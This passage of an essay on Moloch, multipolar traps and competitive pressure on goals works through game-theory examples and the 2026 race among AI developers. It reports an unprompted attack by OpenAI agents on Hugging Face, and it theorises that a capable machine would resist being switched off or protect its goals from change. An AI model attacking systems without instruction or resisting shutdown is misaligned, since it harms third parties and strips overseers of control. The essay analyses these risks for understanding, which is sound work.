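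Alexander hopes that something might live on top of those laws. He compares the economy to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple, fixed rules. These rules can produce elaborate patterns, including some that copy themselves. Trade between the tiny agents might also produce self-copying patterns, which could evolve and eventually become intelligent beings. The economy would be to them what physics is to us. He also suggests that the economy as a whole might come to work like a brain, and might be less ruthless than its parts if it grew out of bargains between them.

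Consciousness would then take no extra resources from any agent, because the patterns would consist entirely of things the agents were already doing. An agent needn't know that it was part of a mind, any more than a neuron does.

Alexander warns readers that the essay descends into "total crackpottery". The patterns would compete with each other, and he accepts that they might build an economy of their own, which the same process could then empty. Large patterns might fare better than small agents if the benefits of intelligence increase with size faster than its disadvantages do, but he gives no argument that they would.

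The patterns might not stay free for long either. An animal changes its surroundings to suit itself, but an intelligent pattern could do so only by changing what the agents around it buy and sell. If this made some trades less profitable, agents that avoided those trades would do better, and the behaviour that made up the pattern would disappear. The pattern would be safe only if what was good for it was also the most profitable thing for every agent to do, and Alexander's picture of the economy gives no reason to expect that.

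## Moloch and competition that costs everyone

Alexander gives his general reasons for pessimism in a better-known essay of the same year, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children to him. Alexander takes the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which blames Moloch for the misery of modern cities. He uses it for outcomes that everyone helps to produce and nobody wants. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the blog Language Log, traces the title of a later experiment with AI systems back to the essay.

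His most extreme case, adapted from Bostrom, is a country with two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule or fails to enforce one. Everyone would like to stop, but each person keeps obeying for fear that the others would kill whoever stopped first.

### Whatever can be traded will be

In the essay's central argument, rivals compete for one thing, such as profit or territory, and get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they care about. Those who take the chance get ahead, and the others have to follow or go under. Once everyone has followed, nobody is ahead any more, and the thing they gave up is gone. If competition is intense enough, Alexander expects this to continue until nobody has anything left to trade for an advantage.

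One of his examples begins with a few rats on an island full of food. They lounge about, eat and make art. Within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to bring it back dies out. A sect that limited itself to two children per couple, or that rationed the island's nuts, would also die out.

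The owner of a clothing sweatshop might like to pay the workers more, but then the clothes would cost more and customers would buy from a cheaper rival. Families compete for houses near good schools, so both parents take jobs to bid more. Prices rise, and the families end up in the houses they would have had anyway, with less time at home. Countries spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on defence, mostly because other countries do.

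Life is better than this suggests, and Alexander gives four reasons. One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they don't have to compete. He thinks humanity is living through a similar period. Physical limits also help, since even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let slaves eat and sleep. Many competitions also reward serving people. A coffee plantation will lose customers if its quality falls too far and workers if it cuts wages too far. Finally, people coordinate, using governments, professional codes and friendships to make rules and punish those who break them.

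Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three. Minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any spare resources. Stimulants let an owner get more work out of a tired slave. Once robots pick coffee more cheaply than people, the plantation no longer needs to attract workers, and people without wages can't afford much coffee. That leaves coordination, and he hopes for a "Gardener", a single power that would optimise for human values.

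Critics often reply that the argument treats competition as nearly perfect, so that anyone who refuses to make a sacrifice loses to someone who makes it. Real firms can waste money for decades and survive. Similarly, the spenders who bought music kept a large share of the wealth until the reinvestors had grown enormously. Alexander's claim is easier to defend as a description of where unrestrained competition would end than as a forecast for any particular century.

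### Two fish farms on one lake

Alexander calls his examples *multipolar traps*, situations in which all parties end up worse off when each makes its best move than they would under an available alternative. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking says Moloch usually involves a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Two players are enough to show how it works.

One of Alexander's examples concerns fish farms that pollute the lake they share. Suppose there are two farms, and each would earn 10 a year in clean water. A farm without a filter releases waste that reduces both farms' earnings by 4 each. Running a filter costs 5.

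| | Farm B runs a filter | Farm B has no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Farm A runs a filter | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 6 |
| Farm A has no filter | A earns 6, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more without a filter, because it saves 5 and loses only 4 to its own waste. The same is true for B, so neither runs a filter and each earns 2, although each would have earned 5 if both had run one.

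The owners still want what they wanted at the start. If they cared about clean water then, they still do, and each would pay up to 3 a year for a deal that made both farms run filters. They could agree to a fine of 2 for any farm that didn't run a filter. Each would then do better by running one, whatever the other did, so neither would ever have to pay the fine.

They might not need the fine if they expect to remain neighbours. Suppose each farm runs its filter until the other stops, then never runs it again. An owner who stops gains 1 this year and loses 3 in every later year, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of another year is always below one in four. Cooperation is harder to sustain with a thousand farms, because nobody can tell whose waste is in the water, and the only way to punish one polluter is to pollute the lake for everybody.

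Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch* argues that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. If this means giving a neighbour's income a twentieth of the weight of one's own, it wouldn't be enough for these two farms. Going without a filter gains an owner 1 and costs the neighbour 4, so the owner would run the filter only if they gave the neighbour's income more than a quarter of the weight of their own. But if the same waste also cost five more farms 4 each, the harm to others would be 24 times the gain, and an owner who was 95 per cent selfish would run the filter.

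Mild concern for others can therefore free people from some traps. It helps less against selection, because owners who spend money to help their neighbours may grow more slowly than owners who don't.

### Rats that give up art and rats that die out

In the fish farm example, both owners stay in business but lose something they value. In selection, those who refuse the sacrifice disappear. Alexander's summary of the process and his story about the rats each cover both cases.

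He doesn't say whether the rats that gave up art still miss it. If they do, they are like the fish farmers, and they would welcome a rule that limited births and left everyone time to compose. If the rats now on the island never cared for art, then rats with different values have replaced the art-lovers, and no rat would value the art that such a rule made possible. The two cases would look the same to a visitor, who would find an island full of rats looking for food.

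Most of the other examples are easier to sort:

| Example | Do the parties keep their values and give up something they value? | Do those who refuse disappear? |
|---|---|---|
| Fish farms | Yes | No, they just earn less |
| Houses near good schools | Yes, parents still want time at home | No, they live elsewhere |
| Arms races | Yes, most would rather spend the money on other things | Sometimes, through invasion |
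| Sweatshops | Yes, if the owner would like to pay more | Yes, through bankruptcy |
| Rats on the island | The story doesn't settle it | Yes |
| Cancer | No, cells don't want anything | Yes, faster-dividing cells crowd out the rest |

Sweatshops involve both a trap and selection. Some owners are trapped into paying low wages reluctantly, and selection removes those who refuse and go bankrupt. Both processes lower the average wage, and over time the industry may contain fewer owners who are reluctant to pay so little.

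Cancer is the clearest case of selection, because cells have no goals to abandon. When a cancer kills the body, it dies too, so selection can destroy what the winners depend on.

Alexander's essay also includes examples with hardly any selection. A scientist who adopts stricter statistical methods alone gains nothing, since this only makes striking results rarer. Scientists who would prefer better methods therefore go on using the old methods, but they keep their jobs and their opinions. One reader of the essay suggested that scientists praise colleagues who are slightly stricter than average. This takes little effort and gradually raises the average without everyone having to change at once.

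### What an agreement can't fix

Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that the essay doesn't adequately separate two problems. One is *negative-sum* competition, which leaves all the participants worse off than some available alternative. The other is competition in which one value system is inherently weaker than another, even if nothing goes to waste. (In the second case the strategy-stealing assumption fails, since an agent with good values can't match its rival just by copying it.)

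A colonisation race can be negative-sum. If everyone uses extra resources to travel faster but arrives in the same order as they would have at a lower speed, those resources are wasted. Each of them would gain from a speed limit. Carlsmith admits that agreeing on one is difficult, but nobody wants the waste to continue, and he expects better technology to make binding commitments easier.

The spenders and reinvestors have the other problem. Neither is wasting anything by its own standard. If the spenders asked the reinvestors to slow down to match them, they would be asking for a sacrifice with nothing in return. They could offer compensation, but any payment large enough to leave the reinvestors as rich as before would leave the spenders poorer, and their share would fall even faster.

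Carlsmith's example is a race through space against "locusts", which only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip machine would agree to a ban on doing this, because it wants the galaxies for paperclips. The locusts would refuse, because they want to burn through galaxies. Showing restraint first can be admirable in a trap that leaves everyone worse off, since it may persuade others to do the same. Carlsmith compares showing restraint against a locust to cooperating with a leopard, because the agent that does it just loses.

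A power-maximiser that wanted to own galaxies rather than use them up would be less difficult, because it would lose something in a destructive race or a war and so would have a reason to sign a treaty. But it would want at least as much from the treaty as it expected to get by competing. The treaty would save what both sides would have wasted on the contest, but if the power-maximiser's values made it the stronger competitor, the side with other ends would still get the smaller share.

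### The race among AI developers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies must improve their models more slowly.

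Amodei's two reasons are that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions. He also warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, and he commits Anthropic to this whatever other companies do. The rest of his plan requires others to cooperate. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

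This looks like a multipolar trap. Anthropic still says it wants the safeguards, but it won't pause for them while a rival is close enough to benefit. Similarly, a fish farmer might run a filter only when the neighbour can't take advantage. Amodei asks for what the farmers needed, an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps it.

The other developers responded much as people in a trap would. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

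Governments were less welcoming. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. If a government would rather win a dangerous race than accept a safe draw, it isn't in the fish farmers' position, and an agreement to slow down offers it nothing. But a government that would welcome a draw might also publicly reject a slowdown if it expected the other side to keep racing.

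Amodei may also have a self-interested reason for his request. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that keeps every company in its present place benefits the leader most, so Anthropic's wish for one is weak evidence that the companies trailing it would be better off too.

By the end of November, Anthropic had taken some further steps on its own. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that it had let six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, work with its new models since mid-October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least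 six weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes these as voluntary first steps and asks for legislation. The law he outlines could include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed wait. A company in a competitive trap would behave like this, accepting a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

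Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after September, including two from Anthropic in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. Evaluators haven't received everything the companies promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says full access has proved expensive and annoying for companies with intellectual property to protect. He also thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to the front itself, even if it does so to set a good example.

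If selection were also at work, cautious developers would be losing ground to less cautious ones, but there is little sign of this so far. Anthropic has emphasized safety more than most of its competitors, and it was successful enough to go public in November. According to the Bulgarian report, its shares rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and a six-week delay is a mild test. A year-long pause might send customers, investors and researchers to other companies, giving developers who never wanted to pause a larger share of the industry.

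The February decision could also mean that Anthropic now cares less about safeguards. From outside, a company that wants safeguards but thinks competition prevents it from keeping them looks much like one that now wants them less. Amodei's request for a binding law is some evidence that Anthropic still wants them, though a market leader might make the same request for commercial reasons. Anthropic's support for the law would be stronger evidence if it continued after the company fell behind.

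## When an agent would rewrite its own values to compete

The fish farmers gave up clean water but still wanted it. An agent that can edit its own goals could instead stop wanting whatever competition makes it give up. It would normally refuse to make that edit, because it judges the edit by its present goals. But if rivals can see its goals and would treat it better if it had different ones, changing its goals might get it more of what it wants now.

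The two arguments meet here, because competition supplies the motive for a change that a single agent decides to make to itself.

### Bostrom's four exceptions

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals, one of which he calls *social signalling*. Suppose the paperclip machine wants to buy ore on credit from the forest machine. The forest machine refuses because it knows the paperclip machine will have no reason to pay once it has the ore. So the paperclip machine adds keeping its agreements as a new final goal and lets the forest machine check the change. It makes fewer clips on the day it pays its debt, but more in total because it got the ore.

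*Social preferences* are similar, except that other agents care about the goal itself, not just what it will lead to. If a rich man will leave his money only to a sincere believer, his nephew has a reason to try to believe. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to frustrate somebody's wishes.

An agent can also have preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Bostrom gives the human example of a couple who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once they have it. They may want to become people who love someone in that way, or want to be parents and accept that the new love comes with the role.

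The remaining exception concerns *storage*, because goals take up memory and computing time. Suppose the forest machine's goals include a long appendix about mangroves, and keeping it uses resources that could grow 100 trees a year. If the machine has a one in a million chance each year of finding a mangrove swamp, and the appendix would then be worth 10,000 trees, its expected value is a hundredth of a tree a year, so the machine should delete it. This exception applies even without rivals, but it matters more in the Malthusian condition, where a worker's wages barely cover its hardware.

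What an agent gains by changing its goals depends on what others around it reward, so these changes don't favour power in particular. The paperclip machine became more honest, and the couple acquired a new goal.

### Winning by becoming unreasonable

The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that having fewer options can help in a conflict, provided the other side knows. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who hoped to scare it away has less reason to attack.

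Changing what one wants can help in a conflict by removing the option to give in. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an example he calls Schelling's answer to armed robbery. A man breaks into a house and tells the owner to open the safe, or he will start shooting the owner's children. The police are fifteen minutes away. Ignoring the threat is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold in the safe, because the man may then kill the whole family so that they can't identify him. The owner takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He now begs the man to go on hurting him and to shoot the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police come.

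The owner was rational to take the drug but acted irrationally under its influence. The philosopher David Gauthier rejected this kind of distinction. He held that if it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is also rational to keep our promises, even when we know that keeping one will be worse for us. In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replies that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it.

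An agent that rewrites its final goals avoids this problem. The paperclip machine now wants to keep agreements, so paying for its ore isn't irrational by its own standard. But this change is more dangerous than taking the drug, which wears off and leaves the owner glad to be himself again. The machine won't want its old goals back when the new one stops being useful, because it now judges everything partly by the new one.

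Human emotions may have some of the same benefits as the drug. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagines a man whose briefcase is worth $200. If somebody steals it, taking the thief to court will cost the man $300 in lost earnings. A thief who knows that the man cares only about money can safely steal from him. But if the man is known to have a temper, and would go to court out of anger, the thief leaves him alone and he never loses the $300.

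Selection can produce a vengeful temper without anyone choosing it. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, studies agents that return harm for harm even though it is too late to prevent the damage, and finds that mutants with this incentive reproduce more successfully. An urge for revenge could therefore spread through a population even if every act of revenge is wasteful.

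### Two firms and their managers

Economists can quantify the benefit. John Vickers described the idea in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985). Fershtman and Judd worked out what happens when the owners of competing firms choose their managers' incentives in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product, and every unit that either sells lowers the price for both. If they sell q_A and q_B units, the profit on each unit is

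12 − q_A − q_B

The firms choose their quantities at the same time. If B sells q_B units, A earns the most by selling (12 − q_B)/2, and if A sells q_A units, B earns the most by selling (12 − q_A)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm sells 4 units, makes a profit of 4 per unit and earns 16.

Now A's owner hands control to a manager and offers a bonus of 3 for every unit sold. The owner can fully offset the bonus by lowering the manager's basic salary. The manager acts as though each unit brought in 3 more than it does, and so sells half of (15 − q_B). B's owner knows this and sells less, because oversupplying the market would leave B worse off. A ends up selling 6 units and B sells 3. A's owner still wants only profit, and makes more of it by putting a manager with a different goal in charge.

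But B's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best bonus in response to the other's, they both settle on 2.4.

| | Units A sells | Units B sells | Profit per unit | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary firms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Only A has an aggressive manager | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both have aggressive managers | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

This is a multipolar trap that neither owner can escape alone. If A's owner went back to pure profit-seeking while B kept its manager, A's earnings would fall from 11.52 to 10.24.

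In the model, an agent gains by changing its goals a little, but not by replacing them. Against an ordinary rival, A does best with a bonus of 3, which leaves its manager still mostly interested in profit. With a bonus of 6, A would earn 16, no more than if it had never hired the manager. With a bonus of 12, A would sell so much that B sold nothing, and A's profit would be zero.

The direction of the change also depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd consider firms that sell slightly different products and choose prices instead of quantities. If one of these firms raises its price, its rival can profitably raise its own. The owners therefore want managers who are *less* eager to sell, and both firms earn more than they would under ordinary managers. When a market contains a very large number of firms, owners gain almost nothing from making managers more or less eager to sell,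 so they go back to rewarding profit. An agent in a vast Malthusian population would likewise gain little from impressing any one rival, so it would no longer have this reason to give up its hobbies, though selection might still work against them.

### When no owner is left

In the model, A always has an owner who wants profit and can dismiss the manager. If B closed permanently, dismissing the manager would be sensible, because A would then be a monopoly and would earn the most by selling 6 units at a profit of 6 each, for a total of 36.

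Suppose that A had no owner and was a machine that had rewritten its own goal to add a bonus of 3 per sale to its profit. After B closed, A would sell 7.5 units and earn 33.75, slightly less than it could, and nobody would be left to object. If it had given itself a bonus of 12 to drive B out, it would go on selling 12 units for no profit forever, because its new goal would give it no reason to change.

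An agent can avoid rewriting its own values by having another agent compete for it. The paperclip machine could build a separate machine with aggressive goals to deal with rivals, and keep the power to switch it off. But a capable machine of this kind has its own reason to protect its goals, and therefore to avoid being switched off. The more power it needs to compete, the harder it will be to switch off.

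### What rivals can see

A gains from its aggressive manager only because B reacts. If B didn't know about the bonus, it would keep selling 4 units. A's manager would sell 5.5, and A would earn 13.75, less than the 16 it earned at the start.

A could earn even more by bluffing than by really hiring an aggressive manager. If B wrongly believed that A had hired one, B would cut back to 3 units, and A could then sell 4.5 and earn 20.25. Since every firm has this reason to lie, B shouldn't believe a mere announcement.

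Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that when agents can see each other's goals, an agent can almost always gain by distorting its own. This holds for almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, and for almost every kind of distortion, provided the distortion is the right size. A small distortion does little direct harm to the player, but it can have a larger effect on how others act. A bonus of 0.2 would lose A only 0.01 if B didn't react, but B's reaction makes A about 0.26 better off overall. Depending on the game, the helpful distortion might be altruism, spite or overconfidence. The theorem doesn't favour any of these, or a taste for power.

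Their result belongs to a line of research that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari began in 1992. In Güth and Yaari's approach, agents act on their own preferences, but selection depends on their actual payoffs. Researchers can then ask whether an agent can get a higher payoff by wanting something else.

The answer depends heavily on whether agents can see one another's preferences. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya find that if nobody can see anyone's preferences, a stable population behaves as if its members cared only about payoffs. If everyone can see them, the only stable outcomes are efficient ones, in which the population's average payoff is as high as possible. Newcomers can disrupt any inefficient outcome by recognising and cooperating with each other while treating everyone else as before.

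According to Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, the earlier paper implies that a stable pattern of behaviour may break down if agents occasionally get a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Pardo shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, the pattern remains stable however often agents receive it, provided that anyone who deviated alone would do strictly worse.

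People have mostly had to judge each other's values from vague impressions, such as a blush or a reputation for losing one's temper. A digital mind might be able to show others its entire code, but that wouldn't prove it hadn't hidden a copy of its old self to take over again once the deal was done. A careful rival would want evidence that the change couldn't be reversed, so the changes of value that impress rivals most are the ones an agent will find hardest to undo.

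### Contracts and mergers

Often an agent can get the same benefit without changing what it wants. Instead of making itself value keeping its word, the paperclip machine could have left some of its steel with a third party, who would give the steel to the forest machine if the payment didn't arrive.

Contracts could also help the two firms. Fershtman and Judd point out that if owners knew exactly what demand would be, they could order their managers to sell a fixed quantity. A rival gains nothing by being aggressive towards a firm whose output won't change. If both owners fixed their output at 4 units, neither would have a reason to do anything else, and each would earn 16. Fershtman and Judd argue that real owners don't do this because they can't predict the market and want managers who can respond to it. This suggests that a contract is enough if an agent can say in advance what it will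 have to do, but that changing its goals has an advantage if it can't, because a new goal will also guide it in situations that nobody foresaw.

The firms could do better still by merging. A single firm would sell 6 units and earn 36, so each owner could take 18. This is exactly what A earned by being the only one with an aggressive manager, except that B's owner gets 18 too instead of 9. (The customers pay more, which is why governments often forbid such mergers.)

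Machines with different goals could merge them in a similar way. The paperclip machine and the forest machine might build a joint successor that gives fixed weights to paperclips and trees, and hand all their resources over to it. This could spare them a war that would use up many of those resources. Neither machine has to be persuaded to abandon its goal, because the successor still pursues both.

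An agent may not even need a contract if it is good at sticking to a policy. Bostrom discusses agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal towards the others because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same for it. But he notes that it could get an equivalent result by choosing, at each moment, to act as if it had that goal. This works in his example because the agent relies on the similarity between its choices and theirs. An agent that has to convince a suspicious rival benefits from acting this way only if the rival can tell that it will continue to do so.

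### The Gandhi pill in small doses

A sensible agent would refuse a single edit that removed everything it cared about, but it might agree to many small edits that together had the same result.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander adapts the story in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. Suppose he would be willing to take five of these pills, but no more. After the fifth, he is only 95 per cent as reluctant to kill as he was originally, and he doesn't see much wrong with dropping to 90 per cent. If each new Gandhi is comfortable with going down another five points, he ends up killing people.

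The two firms can slide in the same way if they have no owners. Suppose each has rewritten itself to value every sale at 2.4 more than the profit, so that it acts as if the 12 in the profit formula were 14.4. Judged by this new goal, each has the same reason as before to rewrite itself again. Every round multiplies the number it acts on by 1.2. Each firm's real profit is 16 before the first round, 11.52 after it, and 2.76 after the second. After the third, both sell below cost and lose about 12.6. The original owners would have stopped at 11.52, because they would have kept judging by profit, and any bigger bonus would have reduced it.

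This example assumes the firms never look further ahead than the next edit. Gandhi can look ahead, and if he sees that the first pill leads to the hundredth, he has a reason not to start. But then he misses out on five million dollars for charity. Alexander suggests building a "Schelling fence", named after Schelling's idea that people can coordinate on a point that stands out. Gandhi could swear an oath to stop after five pills. If he doesn't trust himself, he could give his most valued possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth.

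A machine that can edit its own goals could limit how far its values erode by making itself care a great deal about never falling below 95 per cent of its original commitment to them. That seems a decent defence against a stranger who offers money for each small loss of commitment. It is less reliable in a competition, because a rival may go below 95 per cent, and an agent that keeps to its limit must then accept any resulting disadvantage. The agent must also set the limit early, while it still cares about the values the limit protects.

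Slopes also differ in where they end. If each pill removed 1 per cent of Gandhi's remaining reluctance, he would still have more than a third of his original reluctance after 100 pills. An agent that gives up a fixed proportion of its remaining values at each step never reaches zero, though it could get close enough that nobody would notice the difference.

### Could an agent strip out all its ends?

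The fourth step of the argument from reasoning requires an agent that knowingly removes all its other ends. Alexander was certain that minds able to edit themselves would lose everything unproductive under Malthusian competition. But would any of them choose to remove the last of their other ends?

Suppose an agent that wants only music is competing for an unclaimed region of space. It has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and if it won, it would devote the whole region to music. If it edited itself to want only power, it would have a 90 per cent chance, but it rejects this edit for the same reason that the paperclip machine refused to want only steel.

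The agent might accept a partial edit. If it has a 10 per cent chance of winning the region as it is, and an edited version would have a 90 per cent chance, the edit is worthwhile as long as that version would use more than a ninth of the region for music. The worse the agent's present chances, the smaller the share it should accept. If its chance is one in a million, it should agree to an edit that would leave just over a millionth of the region for music. Fierce competition can therefore give an agent a good reason to cut its goals down to almost nothing.

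Even so, it has no reason to remove what remains of its love of music, because that is all that makes winning worth anything to it. If competition is so fierce that an agent with any end besides power, however small, is sure to lose, there will be no music whatever the agent does. It then has no reason either to remove its ends or to keep them. If such agents do become power-maximisers, some accident or other motive has to cause the change, and selection can then favour the agents that changed.

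This holds even though storing values uses resources. Deleting the mangrove appendix freed up resources for trees. Deleting the goal of growing trees would free up more, but the forest machine would then have nothing it wanted to do with them.

An agent's complete conversion could sometimes serve its old ends, but only if somebody or something else looks after them. A third party could offer to do this in return for the conversion. If a powerful state promised to protect a million square kilometres of forest permanently, the forest machine might agree to become a soldier that wanted only conquest. It would have to be sure that the state would keep its promise, since afterwards it wouldn't care about the forest and might invade. An agent might also convert itself to prevent something worse. If it most wants to stop a rival from filling the galaxy with suffering, and only a power-maximiser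 could defeat that rival, it might be willing to become one.

Temporary conversion is risky because a capable power-maximiser that knew its old values would come back would try to stop them from returning. Parfit's drug is safe partly because the owner is too confused to make plans while it lasts.

Survival is the most plausible motive, because many agents value survival for its own sake, along with other things. Someone who loves music but is terrified of death might give up the love of music to stay alive, then friendship and everything else that took time away from staying alive. Each edit would serve an end the person really had, and the result would be close to Berglas's machine, which does nothing but keep itself in existence.

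Whether an agent would count itself as surviving the last edit to its values depends on what it identifies with. Bostrom imagines a population of software agents that swap memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities. He suggests that it might make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories, so that keeping one's goals would be a large part of surviving. An agent that identified with its final values would see the last edit as its own death, while one that identified with its memories or hardware could make the edit and expect to be there afterwards.

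## Whether an agent with other ends can match a power-maximiser

The main reply to the argument from selection is that an agent may not need to rewrite its values to keep up with its rivals. A paperclip machine could keep its goal, save all its resources and compete as hard as any power-maximiser, then make its paperclips once the competition was over. If every agent with a long-term end did this, they would all behave alike while they competed, and selection would have no differences to act on. On this view, instrumental convergence protects an agent's ends, because the agent pursues power for as long as power is useful and still has something to use it for afterwards.

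### Stealing a strategy

The reply takes its name from a proof about games. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves second can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra mark never harms the player who made it. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to competition over the long-term future in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that an agent with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining influence and so suffers no inherent disadvantage. Suppose AI systems with unintended goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources, while people control the other 99 per cent and have equally capable AI systems working for them. People could divide into 99 groups, each with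 as many resources as the unwanted systems. If those systems find a good way to gain influence, each group can do the same, and by symmetry each should expect to do equally well. People should therefore expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

The argument requires each group to want influence over the distant future and to be able to wait for it. The influence must be flexible, so that a group can decide later what to do with it. Each group must also be able to carry out its rival's strategy without destroying something it cares about. The proof about noughts and crosses works without identifying the stolen strategy, but a real competitor has to find the strategy and use it.

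Wei Dai doubted that people could match a power-maximiser by using AI systems that defer to them. He argued that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that a system that defers to its owner's mistakes may lose to one with no owner. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't have to choose the strategy. An order to start a car company would be too narrow, but an owner could ask for influence to use later for whatever they turn out to want, and let the system work out how to get it. That answers the objection if the owner can trust the system with such a broad order. Building such a system is the problem of AI alignment. The question here is whether some ends would still be a handicap even with such a system.

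### What a goal weighs

In 2012, Carl Shulman estimated the size of the handicap. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising the universe from nearby places at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand as fast as possible.

Any probe that can build more probes has to carry a lot of information, including star maps, engineering knowledge and the program that runs it. Shulman thinks this could come to many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to that total. The fuel, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than the memory, so he suggests that the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. By the time a rival without the instructions had travelled 10 billion light-years, the probe carrying them would be a hundredth of a light-year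 behind, or about four days at close to light speed.

These numbers are guesses, but they could be badly wrong without affecting the conclusion. If the real handicap were a million times larger, the probe would be 10,000 light-years behind, a small fraction of the Milky Way's width. Chance differences in the distances between stars could easily matter more.

If unclaimed resources went on forever in every direction, though, even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would get ahead and surround the slower ones. Shulman points out that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race would end.

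Hanson commented that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control, since the happier civilisation must compete as aggressively as its rival and start using a place only when doing so can no longer affect the race. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe isn't the same problem as finding a human with that much patience. This seems right, but his figure of a trillionth counts only the resources needed to carry a goal. An agent may also fall behind because its goal rules out some ways of competing, or because it can't postpone pursuing it.

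### Who survives in a market

The disadvantage of not waiting has a precise counterpart in economics. Some economists have argued that foolish investors gradually lose their money in markets, so that in the long run only sensible ones matter. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, test this idea for *complete markets*, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, such as a contract that pays out only if it rains in Paris on a certain day a century from now. They prove that if total resources stay within fixed limits, a trader's survival depends entirely on its patience and its beliefs.

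In *The Market Organism* (2006), they work through a simple case where the chance of each event is the same every year. Each trader has a *survival index*:

s = log β − Σ p log(p/q)

- β is the trader's discount factor, or how much it values consumption next year compared with this year. A more patient trader has a β closer to 1.
- p is the true probability of an event and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum, taken over all the possible events, is zero if the trader's beliefs are accurate and positive if they aren't.

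A trader *vanishes*, meaning its consumption falls towards zero, if anybody else has a higher index. Trading every year on the belief that a fair coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads lowers a trader's index by about 0.02. Valuing next year's consumption 2 per cent less would lower it by the same amount.

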